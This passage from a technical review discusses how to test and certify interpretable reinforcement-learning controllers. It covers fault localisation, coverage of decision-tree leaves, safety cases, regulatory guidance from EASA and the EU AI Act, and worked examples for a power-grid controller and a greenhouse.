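The car from the shield example shows the difference. It can avoid a collision only by braking at position 3. Suppose the policy keeps its speed there and brakes hard one step later, at position 5. The car still crashes, although braking was the best action left. The fault is the decision at position 3. Any earlier state in the run from which the car could still have avoided the crash counts as a bug, even if the policy's decision there was good.

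To find the fault, a program works backwards through the failed run and searches for a safe alternative from each state. The best version found at least one fault in 86 percent of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. In the remaining runs, failure may have been unavoidable from the start, or the program may have run out of time or memory. This is especially useful for a decision tree, because a fault is one state and one action, so it can be traced to one leaf.

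Jain and colleagues define a safe state very strictly, which limits the method in open traffic. Another driver could nearly always swerve into the car, so hardly any state would count as safe and the program would find almost no faults. Testers could instead ask how much the policy's action raised the probability of a crash above the lowest achievable level. This would measure criticality by risk instead of reward.

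Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, use a check that takes less work. They run several trained policies on each test and keep the test only if at least one policy passes. A test's difficulty is the share of policies that fail it, except that a test every policy fails scores zero. With five policies, a test that four fail scores 0.8. The filter therefore discards any test that all the available policies fail, even if it reveals a real danger. Every Pong agent that Delfosse and colleagues first tested did badly when the opponent was hidden, so with only those agents, the filter could have thrown out the test that exposed the fault.

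When nobody can say in advance what the right outcome is, metamorphic testing compares two related runs. Gross and colleagues suggest increasing gravity in the spaceship task and checking that the policy uses more thrust. In cart-pole, swapping left and right in the state should swap the direction of the push. A policy that breaks such a rule has a fault, but one that follows it may still be dangerous. For example, a policy that always pushes the cart the wrong way would pass the left-right test.

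### Simulator errors and empty searches

A search for policy failures also tends to find errors in the simulator. If simulated tyres lose their grip at one steering angle, the search may concentrate on that angle and report crashes that no real car would have. Testers can catch such errors by repeating the few reported failures on the real machine or in a more detailed simulator. Too much simulated grip is harder to catch, because it prevents crashes that would happen in reality and so leaves testers no failures to repeat.

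Some searches also alter the state during a run, which can produce states the real system would never reach. Lin and colleagues avoid this by choosing only the starting state.

The 3/n formula can be misleading when a search finds no failures. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues tried a method that trains a generative model to propose tests. On mountain car, 19 of its 20 attempts found no failures in 100,000 tests each. From any one of these attempts, the formula would put the failure rate below 0.003 percent. Random testing of the same network had found 56 failures in 100,000 runs, a rate nearly 19 times as high. The generated tests were concentrated in a small part of the range, and the failures were elsewhere.

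A search that finds no failures does not by itself bound the failure rate. It can still raise confidence if the same search has reliably found planted faults in similar policies. To get a bound, testers need either new runs sampled from normal use or a proof that the search covered every case.

### Using the rules to choose tests

A readable policy gives testers information that the searches described so far did not use. A decision tree's action changes only at its thresholds, so a tester can start runs just on either side of each one. The comparisons that lead to a leaf also specify which states use it. Suppose one leaf handles an emergency that comes up in one run in 100,000. Random testing would need about 300,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of using that leaf at least once, whereas a tester who has read the tree can set up the emergency in the first run.

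Testers can also measure coverage by counting the leaves that test runs have reached. If runs on the power-grid tree have reached 97 of its 100 leaves, for example, the next tests can target the other three. A stricter measure would count every pair of leaves that can be reached on consecutive steps, of which the four-leaf cart-pole tree has at most 16. Testers can also count which units of a neural network have been active, but a unit deep in the network does not come with a short condition for activating it.

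Tests that cover every leaf can still miss a danger. With Branicky's tree, a tester could cover all four leaves by running the system for a quarter turn from the start of each quadrant. Each run would move away from zero, but it would also do so for a quarter turn under either stable law alone, so only a longer run would reveal the danger. A leaf may also cover both safe and unsafe starting states, or states that the closed loop never reaches.

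None of the studies described here has measured whether reading the rules helps testers find more failures with the same number of runs. The closest evidence comes from Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*. They summarise a neural network's behaviour as a graph that people can read. Each node is a group of similar states with a short description, and arrows show how often the network moves between groups. A program called a model checker looks for paths through the graph to groups marked as unsafe. If it finds none, a second search runs the network itself from the states with the highest estimated risk, and shifts those starting states towards unfamiliar ones.

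Le and colleagues reported that, with a budget of 100 runs, the second search found 94 violations in a maze and 86 in a navigation task, more than either of two earlier search methods. On a simulated insulin-dosing task, one of the earlier methods found more violations, but they were closer to situations already in the data. Le and colleagues did not compare their search with random testing. They counted a violation whenever a learned estimate of risk exceeded a threshold, whether or not any harm followed. Since the search started from states that already had high estimates, its counts are weak evidence of how many real failures it found.

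To test whether the readable graph helped, the researchers replaced its groups with those from a standard clustering method. The model checker then found two violations in the navigation task and none in the other two tasks, compared with 5 to 11 per task with the readable graph. But the readable graph also matched the network's actions more often. In the navigation task, it matched them in 83 percent of groups, compared with 60 percent for standard clustering. This closer match, which didn't require anyone to read the graph, may explain the whole improvement. On the insulin task, even the readable graph matched the network in only 37 percent of groups.

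Finding no violations in such a graph is weak evidence that a policy is safe. When Le and colleagues added a shield that replaced risky actions, the model checker found no violations in the maze or the navigation task, but the search on the network itself still reported 63 and 57, respectively. They derive a guarantee that their full method is unlikely to miss a violation, but it assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a group already marked as high-risk. Whether this is true of a new policy is one of the things testing is meant to establish.

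A direct experiment would search the same tree twice with the same number of runs, using its thresholds and leaves only the second time, and compare how many distinct failures each search found. Lin and colleagues' results suggest where a difference might appear. Many failures lay close together in the hardest part of the task, even for networks trained by different methods, so a tester could predict them without reading any policy. Other failures were scattered and did not follow the task's difficulty. Finding those took broad, even testing, and a tester who could read the policy's rules might reach them sooner.

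## What would a complete safety case for an interpretable controller contain?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It explains how a review of the rules, a proof, a set of test runs and a search for failures each support a different part of that claim, and why together they are sufficient.

### How a safety case is built

The safety claim comes first, together with the operating conditions in which it should hold. For a warehouse robot, the claim might be that it will never hit a person while moving at up to 2 metres per second on a dry, level floor. Engineers then list the hazards, meaning the states that can lead to harm, such as the robot moving towards someone it has not detected. For each hazard, they write sub-claims that should together rule it out:

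- the detector reports every person within 4 metres;
- the policy brakes whenever the detector reports someone ahead;
- the brakes stop the robot within 2 metres.

Each sub-claim needs its own evidence, which here could be detector tests, a check of every leaf in the policy's decision tree, and measurements of the brakes. The engineers also have to explain why the sub-claims together are enough, and in this example the sub-claims are not enough. If the detector takes 1.5 seconds to report a person, the robot travels 3 metres before it starts braking and needs 5 metres to stop, but it has only 4. The robot can therefore hit someone even if all three sub-claims are true, and anyone reading the tree would find nothing wrong with it.

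A good safety case also records counter-evidence, such as failed tests, near misses and open doubts, and what the engineers did about each. Otherwise, a certifier can't tell a system without problems from one whose problems went unreported.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, sub-claims below it and evidence at the bottom. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for such arguments and a process for producing the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this process to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 required items of evidence.

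### Finding the hazards

A safety case can only deal with hazards that someone has thought of. One established way to look for hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, whether or not any part has broken. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, work out which system states could lead to them, and ask which control actions could produce those states.

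Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted this method to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their example is a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They divided its flight into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they looked for four kinds of unsafe action:

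- the drone does not avoid a tree in its way;
- it swerves when there is nothing to avoid, and may lose control;
- it turns too late;
- it turns too weakly or stops turning too soon.

The drone's policy is a neural network, so analysts could only look for correlations between flight conditions and unsafe actions. If the policy were a decision tree, they could list every leaf that applies when an obstacle is close and check that each one commands a turn. This would largely establish whether the policy responds to nearby obstacles, but whether the turn is sharp enough would still depend on the drone and the wind.

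The next step is perturbation testing, in which testers disturb the system and see when it fails. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose ranges for sensor noise, blocked vision, delays of up to five frames, slow motors, fog, moving obstacles and wind of up to 40 miles per hour. They published results for wind and for different arrangements of trees, with 20 runs per condition.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Runs that passed the tree |
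|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The paper concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. There were too few test runs to support this. At 95 percent confidence, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent, and 20 runs with one failure are compatible with a rate of up to 22 percent. Even without wind, the drone broke the safety requirement by coming closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres. The table counts those runs as successes because the drone did not crash.

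The analysis did show that the drone needed more practice in wind. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report in their slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55 to 95 percent. If each figure comes from 20 runs, an improvement this large would occur by chance only about once in 240 times. Some of the improvement may have come from a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, which the 2026 paper says was added in the same round of changes.

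The team has to repeat the earlier tests on the retrained drone, including those in calm air. At a 95 percent success rate, one flight in 20 still fails. Testing wind alone is weak evidence of how the drone will handle wind combined with fog and a slow motor. Testing every combination of the eight disturbances at six levels each would take about 1.7 million conditions, or 34 million runs at 20 runs per condition. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every way the drone might fail.

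### A case that stopped at verification

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning and works through an example in which the evidence counted against the safety claim. A simulated vehicle has to reach a goal without running out of energy. It must succeed in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10 percent of missions.

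The process has six stages: setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, planning the training and tests, training, verification and deployment. A separate team plans the verification and keeps its plan from the developers so they can't tune the policy to pass. In the example, this team ran 500 missions with random starting positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle. It also used 5,000 further runs to estimate the probabilities of moving between groups of states, then checked the resulting model.

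| | Required | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three requirements except when it started near the obstacle, where it missed two. Those two misses were enough for Imrie and colleagues to conclude that the vehicle had failed verification, and they recommended going back to the planning stage.

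The favourable results are also weaker than they look. A vehicle that succeeds only 58 percent of the time would match or beat the reported result in about one in nine sets of 500 random runs. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but the table gives only averages, so some missions could have gone far over the limit.

The formulas for the model check also swap two codes that the paper defines, 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal. Taken literally, the formulas require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. This is probably a misprint, since the results make sense, but a safety case needs someone to check for such errors.

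Imrie and colleagues write their requirements for whole sequences of steps because single actions are hard to judge. Their method can include evidence from reading a policy, but it would still require tests and independent verification.

### What regulators ask of explainability

The most detailed official guidance comes from aviation. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight. EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results. Pilots and air traffic controllers need this information during operation, while engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need a more detailed account. That account should help to reveal bias and to show that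 the system has no unintended behaviour.

Besides explainability, EASA requires learning assurance, which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well on new data. EASA calls this a prerequisite, and considers explainability impractical without confidence in how the system performs. It also requires a safety assessment, a security assessment and measures against the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain a model.

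Even with all this evidence, EASA will not at first accept models trained on labelled examples at the two highest assurance levels, which cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. This limit depends on the training method and the danger, so it applies even if the model is readable. EASA does recognise an advantage of readable systems, because it describes machine-learning models as harder to verify than rule-based software. It also reports that some applicants are returning to systems built on explicit knowledge because of aviation's strict safety standards.

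Issue 02 left reinforcement learning for later. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and systems that act with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). It took comments until 12 August. The binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes these specifications as preparation for AI that assists or works in teams with people. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that a second proposal would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

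Industry is writing its own aviation standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing approval methods. It separates systems that stop learning before use from those that continue, but it does not include a test for approving a readable policy.

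UL 4600 calls for a full safety case from developers of autonomous vehicles. ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in bright sunlight, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles. All three call for evidence of how the system behaves in its conditions of use, and reading the controller's rules cannot supply that evidence.

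The EU's AI Act separates explanation from performance most clearly. It lists safety components in electricity supply among its high-risk uses, so it could cover a power-grid controller.

| Article | What it requires of a high-risk system | What a readable policy contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Users can interpret the output and know the system's limits and risks | Most of the explanation, but no performance figures |
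| 14, human oversight | People can notice problems, and override or stop the system | A way to see which action comes next and why |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system performs well enough throughout its life and withstands errors and attacks | Help in designing tests, but no results |

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

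Readability is not sufficient evidence of safety under any of these documents. Safety researchers at the University of York, including Jia, McDermid and Habli, reached the same conclusion about explanations in medicine in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021). They built a safety argument for a model that helps doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator. They found explanations valuable as evidence for parts of the argument, such as the claim that the model relies on medically sensible inputs, but not enough to establish safety by themselves.

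### A worked case for a power grid

The decision tree that outlasted its neural teacher on a simulated power grid is small enough to read, so it makes a good test of what a full case would need. Suppose an operator wants to use it on a real grid of the same design and makes this claim:

> If loads stay in their normal range and at most one line is out of service, the tree and its safeguards will keep every line below 1.2 times its thermal limit for three weeks and end any overload within ten minutes. They will fail to do this in at most one three-week period in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence.

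The published results already rule this out for the tree alone, because the tree failed to complete many test episodes and briefly broke the 1.2 limit in one it completed. The claim therefore has to cover the tree together with safeguards that do not yet exist. The table lists the sub-claims. A sub-claim without evidence counts as failed, even if it is true.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | If only a review exists |
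|---|---|---|
| The rules contain no mistake that an engineer would recognise | A review of all 100 leaves | Partly supported, since reviewers miss faults |
| No permitted configuration overloads a line within its stated load range | Proof from the grid's equations | Fails, because the tree does not contain the equations |
| The system copes with rare emergencies | Tests from critical states | Fails, because nobody has seen the outcomes |
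| It fails in at most one period in 1,000 | 3,000 representative runs without failure | Fails, because rules give no failure rate |
| A bad decision does not reach the grid | Runtime limits and a tested fallback | Fails, because nothing blocks the action |
| The conditions stay as assumed | Monitoring, with a rule for switching off | Fails, because a review happens only once |

The review would still be useful. Dmitruka and Freivalds report that the tree first checks which busbar a particular element is connected to. One leaf covers 89.6 percent of the recorded samples and always reconfigures substation 8. Most of the smaller leaves shown near the top of the tree reconfigure substation 3. A reviewer can see within minutes that the controller relies heavily on two actions, and can ask what happens when maintenance has locked substation 8. That question could add a new hazard to the analysis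 and lead to a new test.

It would also make the proof easier. The grid has 57 points where a line, generator or load connects to one of two busbars, which allows about 10¹⁷ combinations. But if the tree mostly uses two actions, the operator could permit perhaps 50 configurations and block the rest. In the usual simplified equations, the flow on each line in a given configuration is a weighted sum of the loads and generator outputs, so a computer can find the highest flow that the permitted loads can cause. Checking 20 lines in 50 configurations, with every line in service or any one out, takes 21,000 such calculations. The equations leave out voltage, so the operator has to add a safety margin and check it against more detailed simulations.

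For the critical-state tests, testers could start with a heavily loaded line and disconnect each of the 20 lines in turn, repeating this in states that use each of the 100 leaves. That makes 2,000 tests, minus any combinations that cannot occur. The tests might find failures like the one in a published episode where all four controllers failed at about the same time. If no permitted action could have prevented that failure, the claim has to exclude those conditions or the case has to include what human operators will do in them.

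The 3,000 runs for the statistical estimate would need only about 15 hours of computing at the speed Dmitruka and Freivalds report, excluding the time the safeguards take. Collecting the same evidence on the real grid would take 173 years. Getting enough data for the simulations is harder than finding the computing time, because the operator would need thousands of new, realistic patterns of load and faults. Their dataset contains 1,004 episodes, of which they kept 200 out of training. Even if all 200 ended without failure, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.5 percent.

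Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest four runtime safeguards: strict filters on actions, checks of what would happen if a component failed, detection of uncertain states, and a return to conservative operation in unfamiliar conditions. The fallback needs its own evidence, because an option that seems conservative can perform badly. In the published tests, doing nothing did far worse than every other controller. Handing control to a person works only if that person can understand the situation and act before the line overheats. EASA (2026) likewise warns, in a paper for aviation authorities, that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

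Once the system is running, the operator should compare the predicted flows with the measured ones and count how often the filter blocks an action. Because each decision uses one identifiable leaf of the tree, the operator can also easily track how often the controller uses each leaf. If the main leaf's share of stressed states fell from about 90 percent to 60 percent, the grid would be spending more time in states that the tests had rarely covered. The operator should decide in advance how large a change will switch the controller off. Imrie and colleagues describe an earlier safety argument for reinforcement learning, by Bragg and Habli (2018), that also relies on continuous monitoring and a safe way to hand over control when something goes wrong.

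### When a review and modest testing are enough

A thermostat does not need a safety case of this size. Engineers have long approved simple controllers after reading the logic, doing a few calculations and running some tests, and most of these controllers have worked well. EASA's 2026 paper supports matching the effort spent on evidence to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It also states that a tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The grid tree might qualify for lighter treatment if it only made suggestions and a separate program and an engineer checked each one before anyone acted on it.

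Review with modest testing is reasonable when

- a wrong action can do little harm, or a separate device prevents anything worse;
- engineers know the machine well enough to calculate how it will respond, including delays;
- the tests cover the conditions of use, and someone would notice if those conditions changed;
- there are few enough copies and hours of use that rare failures do not add up to serious harm.

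Suppose a decision tree with three comparisons opens the vents of a greenhouse according to temperature and wind. Whatever the tree does, a mechanical thermostat opens the vents at 40 degrees and a spring closes them in a storm. An engineer reads the tree, checks how quickly the greenhouse heats up, and watches the system for 100 days without a failure. This record supports only a failure rate below 3 percent per day, or up to 11 failures a year, but each failure would only leave some tomatoes warm for an afternoon. If a manufacturer then sells the same controller to 10,000 growers without the thermostat and spring to save money, the same record is compatible with 300 failures a day, each of which could destroy a crop.
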